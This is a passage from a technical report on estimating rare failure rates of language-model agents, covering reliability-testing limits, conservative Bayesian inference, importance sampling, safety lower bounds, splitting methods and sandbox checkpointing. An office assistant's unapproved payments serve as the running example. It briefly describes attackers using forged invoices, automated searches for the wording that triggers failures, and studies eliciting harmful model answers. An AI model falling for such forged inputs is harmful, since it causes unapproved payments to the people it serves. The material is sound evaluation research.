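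### Properties without a deadline

All of these calculations need a verdict on every run, which is why the payment rule has a time limit. An evaluator with extra knowledge of the system can sometimes do without the limit. Budde and colleagues explain that a simulation may end once it enters a group of states that contains no failure and that it can never leave. To recognize such a group from samples, a tool has to store the states it has visited and needs some information about the system's structure, such as the smallest probability of any possible transition. This is easy for many models in verification research because every such group is a single state.

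We have little of this knowledge about a language-model agent. Its state includes the whole conversation, which grows with each call, so the agent rarely returns to an earlier state. Some tokens also have extremely small probabilities. Even for tiny systems, general bounds can be useless in practice. Budde and colleagues derived a cutoff for estimating average rewards that exceeded 500 million steps for a system with five states and no transition less likely than 5%.

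If the assistant's harness ends every task at 200 calls, a claim about the first 200 calls covers the whole run.

### Choices by users and attackers

A failure rate also depends on the choices of users and attackers. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues replaced the open choices in models with random ones, giving each option equal probability. This makes sampling possible, but the resulting failure rate describes users and attackers who choose at random. If the assistant always falls for one of 1,000 wordings of a forged invoice and never for the others, the test measures a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, even though an attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time.

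To get a limit that holds for every listed choice, the evaluator can test each one separately. With ten kinds of forgery, dividing the 5% error equally leaves 0.5% for each. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,296 clean runs per kind, or 52,960 in total, which costs about $265,000 at $5 per run. Adding kinds barely changes the number of runs per kind but raises the total almost in proportion.

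Alternatively, an attack program can search for the worst option, and the evaluator can then measure the assistant's failure rate on it with fresh runs. This takes less work when there are thousands of options. But the limit applies only to the option the search found, so a low failure rate may mean the assistant is robust or the search was weak.

### Very small failure rates

Long before language models existed, engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants found that showing a tiny failure rate takes a great deal of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Software at that limit runs for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would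 still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input was 0.98 in the first version measured and 0.0008 in the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

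Extrapolation also assumes that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that gaining confidence in the fix requires running the software for a long time again. This is a serious problem for agents because if the company rewrites the assistant's instructions after a bad payment, the change could affect any of its behavior. The clean runs of the old version then no longer support a limit for the new one.

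Not all software is as hard to test as flight control. Butler and Finelli's formula for the average testing time before a failure appears is approximately

$$\frac{\text{time per test}\times\text{uses during the mission}}{\text{tolerated probability of any failure}}.$$

A flight controller that handles ten inputs per second has a huge number of uses. A system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. The office assistant falls between these, at 10,000 runs a month. The company can test thousands of copies in parallel, so money rather than time limits the testing. If we replace the time per test with its $5 cost and tolerate a 5% chance of any failure in a month, the average cost before a failure appears is $1 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is within this limit costs about three times as much, in line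 with the $2.9 million calculated earlier.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that software will run for another period $t$ without failing, after a clean period $t_0$, is

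$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So after 10,000 clean runs, there is a 50% chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean. For a 95% chance, the company needs 190,000 clean test runs, compared with 584,000 by the exact binomial method. The numbers differ because the two methods calculate different things, but neither method makes it practical to demonstrate ultra-low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

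In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that what testing can show depends on the system and the budget. They reject the common reading that the earlier paper set a fixed limit of about 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, and note that cheaper computers have made much longer tests possible. They add that when tests become very long, doubts about the test software and the grader matter more than the number of runs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

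Importance sampling and splitting can reduce the number of runs needed by changing how the runs are generated. Using evidence from before the tests can also reduce it.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

An evaluator usually has some evidence about the failure rate before testing. The company may have used earlier versions of the assistant for a year, or its harness may block most unapproved payments. Bayesian inference can use such evidence, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, and few people can honestly say how likely they consider each possible failure rate.

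In conservative Bayesian inference, the evaluator states only a few beliefs, and the method reports the least favorable result across every prior distribution that fits them, as described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues studied claims that rest on an expert's stated confidence in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

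Suppose the evaluator believes with probability $\theta$ that the assistant's failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000, and wants to show that it is at most $b$ = 1 in 1,000. The least favorable prior makes clean runs as weak as possible as evidence for the claim. It puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, and the remaining probability just above $b$, where the claim is false but clean runs are still fairly likely. After $n$ clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is then at least

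$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

| Initial belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs for a 95% probability that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

With an initial belief of 80%, the evaluator needs 42% fewer runs than the 2,995 the exact method requires. The 95% here is a probability about the assistant, given the evaluator's beliefs, not a confidence level. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete 830 runs without a failure 44% of the time, so the shorter test gives much less protection if the initial belief is wrong.

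The belief therefore needs its own evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for an observer who starts from ignorance. If three earlier assistants all had failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000, the probability that a fourth does too is 4/5, or 80%. But this treats the four as comparable, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. A new assistant built on a different language model may have little in common with the earlier ones.

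Nearly all the support for a claim of an extremely small failure rate has to come from prior evidence. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that the assistant never makes an unapproved payment, and wants to show that its failure rate is at most 1 in a million. In the worst case, 3,000 clean runs raise the evaluator's confidence in that bound from 90% to only 90.03%.

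## Importance sampling for failures too rare to observe

An evaluator who wants to show that the assistant fails at most once in a million runs needs about three million runs without a failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that estimating a probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by using a modified copy of the model that fails more often, then correcting the estimate to account for the modification.

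### How the reweighting works

The changed copy is called the proposal model. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model produces run $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal model produces it. The evaluator samples $n$ runs from the proposal and gives each one the weight $P(y)/Q(y)$. If $f(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate of the original model is

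$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,f(y_i).$$

A failing run that the proposal $Q$ produces 1,000 times as often as the original distribution does counts for a thousandth as much, so on average each failing run contributes exactly its original probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased if $Q$ can produce every failing run that the original distribution can. A failure with zero probability under $Q$ will never appear in the sample, however many runs are drawn.

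Suppose a user asks the office assistant to pay an invoice that the manager has not approved, and the outcome depends on a single decision:

| Decision | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Request approval | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 1.111 |

If 1,000 runs of the proposal include 104 unapproved payments, the estimated rate is 104 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1.04 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 1.1 million runs for the same precision. At $5 a run, importance sampling costs $5,000, compared with $5.6 million for ordinary sampling.

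With only one decision, the evaluator could have read the 0.0001 directly from the model. Sampling is necessary because a real failure can follow countless different texts, each with its own probability. The weights of failing runs then differ, which makes the estimate less precise. A formula that Yang and colleagues derive for the variance is equivalent to

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{1+D}{r}-1\right)},$$

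where $p$ is the true failure rate, $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and $D$ is the variance of the failing runs' weights divided by the square of their mean. In the payment example, $r$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 0. A good proposal fails often and keeps $D$ small, which means making all failures more common by roughly the same factor. The perfect proposal would produce only failures, in their original proportions. Building it would require knowing the failure rate already.

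To compute a weight, the evaluator needs the probability that the original model assigns to each token in text written by another model. An interface that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities. Making the proposal usually also requires access to the model's parameters. So a company that rents a closed model for its assistant would have to ask the developer to run the test.

### Harmful answers near 1 in 10,000

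Testing only one answer per request can miss a large risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. They sampled one answer per request at temperature 0, then 10,000 per request at temperature 1. A judge model classified each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

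| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small open models, well behind the current leaders. The judge also makes mistakes, and even rare ones matter with so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even if the model were perfectly safe. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the higher figures.

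Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues built proposal models. They used activation steering, which shifts the numbers passing between a model's layers and so makes a chosen kind of answer more likely. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the proposal further from the original, which makes the weights less equal. Two adjustments limit this problem:

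- **Mixing.** At each token, the proposal averages the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. Anything the original can write then remains possible.
- **Switching.** The steered model writes only the first part of an answer, and the original model finishes it. Every token after the switch has the same probability under both models, so it leaves the weight unchanged.

The researchers chose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point by sampling answers under many combinations of these settings for a tenth of the requests. They picked the combination that made the harmful answers most likely, weighting each answer in proportion to its probability under the original model. This is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique in rare-event simulation. They used the chosen combination for all requests.

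The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harmful answers that occur around once in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. On questions designed to invite flattery or made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for rarer behaviors.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful answers. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary answers contain one harmful answer on average. If one appears, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so the reference values are very uncertain. The comparison also leaves out every request for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. It therefore shows that the method works at rates ordinary sampling can measure, but cannot confirm much smaller estimates.

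Some of the estimates were far smaller. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. When another model reworded the question without trying to make it more effective, the estimate for one version was 1.5 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. Nobody could confirm the 5 in a trillion that way. Even if it is accurate, it applies to one exact wording, and a user who phrases the question differently may face a risk hundreds of millions of times higher. (Angell and colleagues also use the estimates to forecast risk on new requests.)

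### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues avoided uncertain reference values by choosing events whose probabilities they could measure another way. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in a short story. An ordinary run gives an unbiased estimate of the token's chance of appearing, even if the token never appears in that run. The estimate is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives the token at each position until it first appears. About a million ordinary runs were enough to measure probabilities near one in a billion with a standard error of about 1%.

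The researchers collected 319 events this way and by direct counting, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 involved one token, ten involved three tokens, and 63 involved a profanity score above some threshold.

The method, Iterative Unalignment, creates a proposal distribution by training small changes to the model's parameters. The training aims to make the event more likely while keeping next-token probabilities close to the original model's. It automatically adjusts the balance between these aims, putting more emphasis on staying close to the original model when the importance weights become too unequal.

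At first the event almost never occurs, so training has no examples to learn from and instead rewards a related signal that is easier to increase. For the payment rule, the signal could be the probability of calling the payment tool. The proposal would then also make many approved payments, which waste runs but are otherwise harmless because the grader doesn't count them. A signal that covered only some kinds of unapproved payment would be much worse, because training could make the other kinds even rarer.

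For single-token events on GPT-2 with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, importance sampling improved efficiency by a factor of more than 800 on average, including training. For 50-token stories, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value took about 1,100 samples from the proposal, compared with 92 million from the original model. Including training, this took 37 minutes of computing time on one GPU instead of 25 days.

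The gains were much smaller for events that required three tokens. They were at most 35-fold when the order of the tokens was fixed and 11-fold when any order counted, because a proposal for the any-order case has to cover more ways for the event to occur. Errors were also larger with Gemma-2 than with GPT-2. The training signal suited the single-token events almost perfectly, since it was the probability of the target token itself. A proposal trained on one token had larger errors when Yang and colleagues tested it on events that required further tokens or allowed alternatives.

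The training it requires also makes importance sampling a poor choice for failures that are only moderately rare. For one three-token event with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, it used about 59 times as much computing time as ordinary sampling. In the single-token experiments, training a proposal took 38,400 runs. At $5 a run, that many runs of the office assistant would cost $192,000. The 2,995 clean runs that support a limit of 1 in 1,000 cost $15,000. Importance sampling could save money for a target of one in a million, where ordinary testing costs $15 million, but only if it still worked on runs as long as the assistant's.

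### Why long runs are the obstacle

Neither study tested an agent. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason before answering. The texts in Yang and colleagues' experiments were at most 50 tokens long, about the length of one tool call.

In principle, the formula extends to agents. Angell and colleagues write down a version for conversations with a simulated user, but do not test it. The user's replies have the same probabilities whichever model is talking, so they cancel out of the weight, and the same is true of tool results. What remains is one ratio for every token the model writes:

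$$\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{P(\text{token }\ell\mid\text{everything before it})}{Q(\text{token }\ell\mid\text{everything before it})}.$$

A long email in the assistant's inbox therefore adds nothing to the product, but every token of the assistant's own reasoning does.

Small differences multiply. Suppose that at each step the original model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and the proposal chooses between them with equal probability. The ratio is 1.1 for one token and 0.9 for the other, so it averages 1, and its square averages

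$$\frac{1.1^2+0.9^2}{2}=1.01.$$

After $L$ such steps, the squared weight averages $1.01^L$. Dividing the number of runs by this average gives the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative.

| Steps | Average squared weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 91,000 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 61,000 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 14,000 |
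| 1,000 | 21,000 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 440 million | less than 1 |

At 1,000 steps, a typical run contains about 500 of each token and has a weight of 1/152. The average weight is still 1, because a few extremely rare runs have very large weights. A sample of ordinary size will probably contain none of them, so the estimate will usually be far too low.

In the earlier payment example, the proposal made failures 1,000 times as common. If the weights of failing runs also varied in this way, then by the variance formula importance sampling would lose its whole advantage after 694 steps, and ordinary sampling would be more precise beyond that point. An assistant that writes 50 tokens for each of its 200 calls takes 10,000 steps, which makes the average squared weight about $10^{43}$.

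Yang and colleagues found that their method held up fairly well as texts grew from 10 to 50 tokens, with its efficiency gain falling from about 1,750 to 950 times. They suggest that the pull toward the original model at every token may explain this. But keeping the average squared weight at 7.3 over 10,000 tokens would require an average of 1.0002 per token, which leaves very little room to make failures more common.

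The evaluator can instead change the model at only a few points. If the proposal differs from the original for 50 tokens and matches it everywhere else, only those 50 contribute to the weight, however long the run is. Angell and colleagues' switching uses this principle. The evaluator might change the model only at the tokens that determine whether the assistant calls the payment tool.

This requires knowing where failures begin. The month-end failure, for example, followed a misleading summary of the conversation. If a language model wrote that summary, the rare event may be the misleading summary, with the agent likely to pay after reading it. A proposal that changes only the payment decision would then barely increase the frequency of this failure.

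Another option is to leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting, which copies promising partial answers and continues each copy with the original model.

### Precise estimates that are far too low

An importance-sampling estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong if the proposal rarely produces one of the ways to fail. Suppose the assistant can make an unapproved payment in two ways:

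| Cause of the payment | Original model | Proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's false claim of approval | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.00005 |
| A misleading summary | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 runs of the proposal, about 200 fail because of a false claim, and there is a 99% chance that none fails because of a summary. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, with an apparent standard error of 6%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single payment caused by a summary raises the estimate to about 9 in 1,000, which is 90 times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, as expected in theory, but the evaluator makes only one estimate.

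The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, computed from the weights of the failing runs. Here all 200 observed failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when unobserved failures make the true spread of the weights arbitrarily large.

The weights of all runs should also average 1. This check can expose a proposal that rarely samples a large share of the original model's behavior. In the example, however, the missing failures lower the average by only 0.00009, which is too little to detect when chance alone moves it by about 0.016.

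Comparing several independent samples helps only if at least one of them contains the missing failure. Yang and colleagues tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly rewrites the ends of texts and favors versions closer to the event. It estimated two of five token events well but never produced the three rarest, which each had a probability below 2 in a million, so it estimated their probabilities as zero. When every chain of rewritten texts misses the event, the chains can still pass the standard test, which checks whether they agree with each other.

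A more useful check starts with failures already known from other sources, such as attacks by testers or incidents with an earlier version. The evaluator computes the probability of each failing run under both models. If a known failure has a weight of 9, as in the second row of the table, the proposal undersamples it and needs changing. Training several proposals with different signals can also reveal gaps. If their estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement proves little because they may all miss the same failure.

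The evaluator can also take half of the runs from the original model and compute the weights for the combined sample. No weight can then exceed 2, which prevents the wild overestimate. But 1,000 runs would still have only about a 5% chance of including the failure caused by a summary.

No diagnostic can rule out a missed failure. The probabilities of all runs add up to 1 under each model, so a proposal that makes some runs more likely must make others less likely. An unknown failure might be among the runs that the proposal produces no more often than the original model does. Ruling out every such failure down to a rate of one in a million, at 95% confidence, still takes about three million runs. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate, but it cannot reduce the number needed for an upper limit that holds regardless of what the proposal misses.

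Changing the definition of failure can also create a gap. Liu and colleagues note that a proposal built for one definition may not work under another. If a proposal made only unapproved payments more common, and the company then decides that paying the wrong supplier also counts as a failure, the evaluator can't simply regrade the old runs.

Underestimates can also distort comparisons between methods. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. Yang and colleagues show that by this measure, their method appeared to improve most on the token for which its estimates were worst, because those estimates were usually far too low. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that lets evaluators choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. In their experiments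 on very small language models, the best method depended on this choice. When underestimates carried a heavy penalty, a method that tended to estimate too high could score better. This makes sense for a rule about payments, where a false sense of safety does more harm than some unnecessary caution. They also point out that importance sampling over inputs, which searches for prompts that trigger a rare output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and returns zero.

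### Lower bounds from failures actually found

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, make a more modest claim that does not depend on covering every way to fail. For a fixed prompt, all possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The method searches the tree for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities:

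1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Choose the partial answer that looks most promising, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activity resembles that for known harmful answers.
3. Extend it by each of the most probable next tokens.
4. If a checker finds one of the extended answers harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it. Otherwise, keep it for later.
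5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The total can never exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it includes only harmful answers and counts none of them twice. If the search works badly, the total is still a valid lower bound, but a looser one. Unlike a 95% confidence limit, the bound has no 5% chance of being wrong, although it does rely on the checker. The method also requires that an answer that is already harmful stay harmful whatever follows. The payment rule meets this condition, since later approval does not undo a violation.

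Nazeri and colleagues compared their bounds with binomial limits from ordinary sampling, giving each method a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank, their highest bound was 1.34 in a million. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so its limits were 0 and 10%. Other bounds were much smaller, including one of about 4 in $10^{34}$, and some were zero. In several experiments the checker only looked for certain words, so those bounds measure how likely the words are, whether or not the answer would help a criminal. Each bound also applies only to one prompt at one temperature, with the model limited to its 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step.

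A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the bound for the bank question is 1.34 in a million, a harmful answer is at least that likely, but the rate could still be 5% because the search may have missed nearly all of the harmful answers. A bound of zero is compatible with any failure rate.

These experiments also covered only single answers of at most 128 tokens, and length is an obstacle here too. If every token has a probability of 90%, a particular 128-token answer has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, and a particular 10,000-token agent run has a probability of about $10^{-458}$. Adding up the probabilities of individual runs would therefore never reach a useful total. The probabilities of tool results and user replies don't cancel here as they do in importance sampling, so the evaluator also has to know them or fix the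 results and replies in advance.

For the assistant, the evaluator could script the month-end work up to the moment before the payments, with one approval still pending, and search only the next few dozen tokens. Suppose the search shows that the assistant pays the pending invoice with probability at least 5%. If the scripted situation represents 3% of the tasks in the January log, the overall failure rate is at least 1.5 in 1,000, which refutes the claim of 1 in 1,000. If this lower bound were one in a million, the claim could be true or false.

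## Branching runs at intermediate points to reach rare failures

Importance sampling changes the model to make failures common, but on long runs the changes accumulate and make the weights almost useless. With splitting, the evaluator keeps the original model, pauses runs partway, copies the ones closer to a failure and lets each copy continue separately, so most of the testing is spent on runs that are already close to failing.

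*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips on average. The probability of at least three heads in eight flips is about 1 in 9,600, so ordinary simulation rarely produces them. If the first flip is heads, the tester makes seven copies of that sequence and continues each with its own flips. If one copy gets another head, the tester makes five copies of it. Each of these that reaches three heads counts as 1/35 of a success, because the copying created 35 times as many chances to get there.

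### Why several small steps cost less than one large one

For an agent, the evaluator defines a series of levels, each closer to the failure, with the failure itself as the last. If $E_k$ means that a run reaches level $k$, and no run can reach a level without passing the earlier ones, the failure probability is a product:

$$p=P(E_1)\times P(E_2\mid E_1)\times\dots\times P(E_m\mid E_{m-1}).$$

The evaluator estimates each factor separately:

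1. Start 1,000 runs and stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends.
2. Record the share that reached the level, and save the state of each of those runs.
3. Draw 1,000 times at random from the saved states, and continue each copy until it reaches the next level or ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level, then multiply the recorded shares.

Suppose there are six levels and a run at any level has a 10% chance of reaching the next, so $p$ is one in a million. Each share rests on about 100 successes in 1,000 partial runs, which gives it a squared relative error of 0.9/100, or 0.009. The six add up to 0.054, and the square root is 23%. Ordinary sampling would need

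$$\frac{1}{10^{-6}\times0.054}\approx 18.5\text{ million}$$

complete runs for the same precision. At $5 each, they would cost over $90 million, while the 6,000 partial runs would cost at most $30,000.

*Model Checking as Control* (2015) notes that the variance is lowest when the levels are spaced so that each is roughly equally likely to be reached from the one before. If the evaluator divided the same 6,000 partial runs between two levels, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error would exceed 80%. With five levels at 50% and a sixth at 1 in 31,250, the estimate would be zero about 97% of the time.

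This calculation assumes that all runs at a level have the same chance of failing later. In practice, some runs can't lead to a failure, and copies of the same run have much in common. The exact binomial limit therefore doesn't apply to the copies. To measure the error, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure several times from the beginning.

The number of copies can also grow exponentially. If the evaluator makes ten copies of each run that reaches a level, and half of them reach the next, the number of runs grows fivefold per level, or more than 15,000-fold over six levels. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, call this the most troubling way for splitting to go wrong. They also point out that splitting has an advantage over importance sampling because no run's weight can exceed 1, which limits how much a single unusual run can distort the estimate.

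### The Weighted Ensemble algorithm

Liu and colleagues adapt Weighted Ensemble, a splitting method from molecular simulation that keeps the number of runs fixed. They apply it to partly written answers, but the steps would be the same for an agent. Suppose the evaluator gives the office assistant the month-end task 1,000 times, with one of the 30 approvals still pending. Each run starts with a weight of 1/1,000.

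1. **Extend.** Continue every run with the original model to the next checkpoint, say call 131.
2. **Group.** Sort the runs by how likely they seem to fail. Here, ten runs contain a summary that omits the pending approval, and 990 do not. The groups have total weights of 0.01 and 0.99.
3. **Resample.** Divide the 1,000 places equally between the groups. Fill the 500 places in each by drawing from its runs, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each of the ten dangerous runs gets about 50 copies, and many of the others disappear.
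4. **Carry the weights.** Share each group's total weight equally among its new members. A dangerous copy now weighs 0.00002 and an ordinary one 0.00198.
5. **Repeat** until all runs have ended, then add up the weights of those that failed.

If 100 of the 500 dangerous copies pay the pending invoice, the estimate is 100 × 0.00002, or 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would give the same answer on average, but from about two failing runs instead of 100. Branching reduces the relative error from 71% to 33%. The error doesn't fall further because copying runs gives no information about whether ten dangerous runs in 1,000 is typical.

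The estimate is unbiased whatever grouping the evaluator uses. Take a run with weight $w$ in a group with total weight $W$ and $n$ places. On average it gets $nw/W$ copies, each with weight $W/n$, so their expected total weight is

$$\frac{nw}{W}\times\frac{W}{n}=w.$$

Resampling therefore redistributes sampling effort without adding or removing probability on average. Runs follow the original model between checkpoints, so those segments need no correction.

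The variance does depend on the grouping. Liu and colleagues show that for a large number of runs $N$, each intermediate checkpoint adds

$$\frac1N\sum_b\frac{\pi_b^2}{\alpha_b}\,(U_b+V_b)$$

to the variance of the estimate. For each group $b$, $\pi_b$ is its probability under the original model and $\alpha_b$ is its share of the places. $V_b$ measures how much the chance of eventual failure differs among the group's members, and $U_b$ how much that chance will change before the next checkpoint. Good groups contain runs with similar prospects.

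### How much it saved on language models

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model with 33 million parameters would continue a children's story in a toxic way. They got a probability of 12.4 in a million from more than a million ordinary samples, while each Weighted Ensemble estimate used 14,336 samples.

| How they grouped partial stories | Average estimate, per million | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency relative to ordinary sampling |
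|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal activity, later toxicity score | 12.9 | 3% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 18.6 | 6% | 0.38 |
| At random | 21.4 | 91% | 0.18 |

The first row is the best of three versions that used internal activity, and the other two had efficiencies of 2.02 and 1.01. A twofold gain is far smaller than the 3,000-fold gain in the idealized case, but the method greatly reduced the risk of wrongly estimating a rate of zero, since 14,336 ordinary samples would contain no toxic story 84% of the time. The toxicity score worked badly by itself because a story's opening rarely shows whether it will turn toxic.

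The average estimates shouldn't be used to rank the methods. The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its exact 95% interval runs from 6.6 to 21.2 per million, which includes nearly all of the averages.

The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate. In three categories with reference probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, the average of five estimates was off by 14% to 26%. Two methods that change the model were off by 31% to 129%. But averaging five estimates from ordinary sampling, each also using 1,024 samples, would typically be off by about 7% to 28%, so these results don't show an advantage over ordinary sampling.

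The benefit was clearer when Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling and regraded the saved stories. For the widest definition, grouping by internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference, while the methods that change the model gave estimates about 60% too low. A company that adds "paying the wrong supplier" to its list of failures could also regrade old runs, although the way those runs were grouped might make the new estimate imprecise.

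### Splitting activations or prompts

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations, rather than to partial answers, to estimate how often a randomly chosen input makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. They collect the activations that inputs produce just before the model chooses a token, and fit a probability distribution to them. They then repeatedly discard the activations that favor the target token least, copy the rest and change the copies slightly.

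Parulekar and Liu tested this on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. Some activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input. They say their estimates are not a safety certification, and they leave multi-step failures to future work.

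In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues apply splitting to prompts, which requires no access to the model's internals. They start with 1,000 prompts of random tokens, keep the 10% that produce the longest answers, and make small changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer below a minimum length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive minimums were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 answers, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.35 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would be expected to contain about one such answer.

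These probabilities are for prompts made of random tokens, which few users type. Drawing the prompts from a different small model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as a measure of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

### Copying the agent's environment

An evaluator can branch a chatbot's answer by copying text alone, but branching an agent's run also requires copying the files, accounts and databases the agent has changed by the checkpoint. If two copies of the office assistant share a payment ledger and one pays the pending invoice, the other finds it already paid. Each copy needs its own mailbox, calendar, files, ledger and approval register, as they were at the checkpoint.

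*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores such states. Between tool calls, it freezes the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's programs run, and saves its files and running processes. Remote services often have no way to save their state, so Planarian records how to undo each change. For example, before the agent alters a database row, Planarian stores the old values. Planarian rejects any request it cannot undo. On system administration, software and database tasks, saving and restoring added 1% to 3% to completion time.

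Undoing changes lets an agent go back, but it doesn't allow several copies to run side by side. Planarian therefore blocks a new copy from using a remote service that only supports undoing. An evaluator could run the copies one after another and undo the changes in between, but some actions, such as emailing a supplier, can't be undone. For the assistant, putting simulated mail and payment services inside the sandbox would be more practical, because each saved state would then include them.

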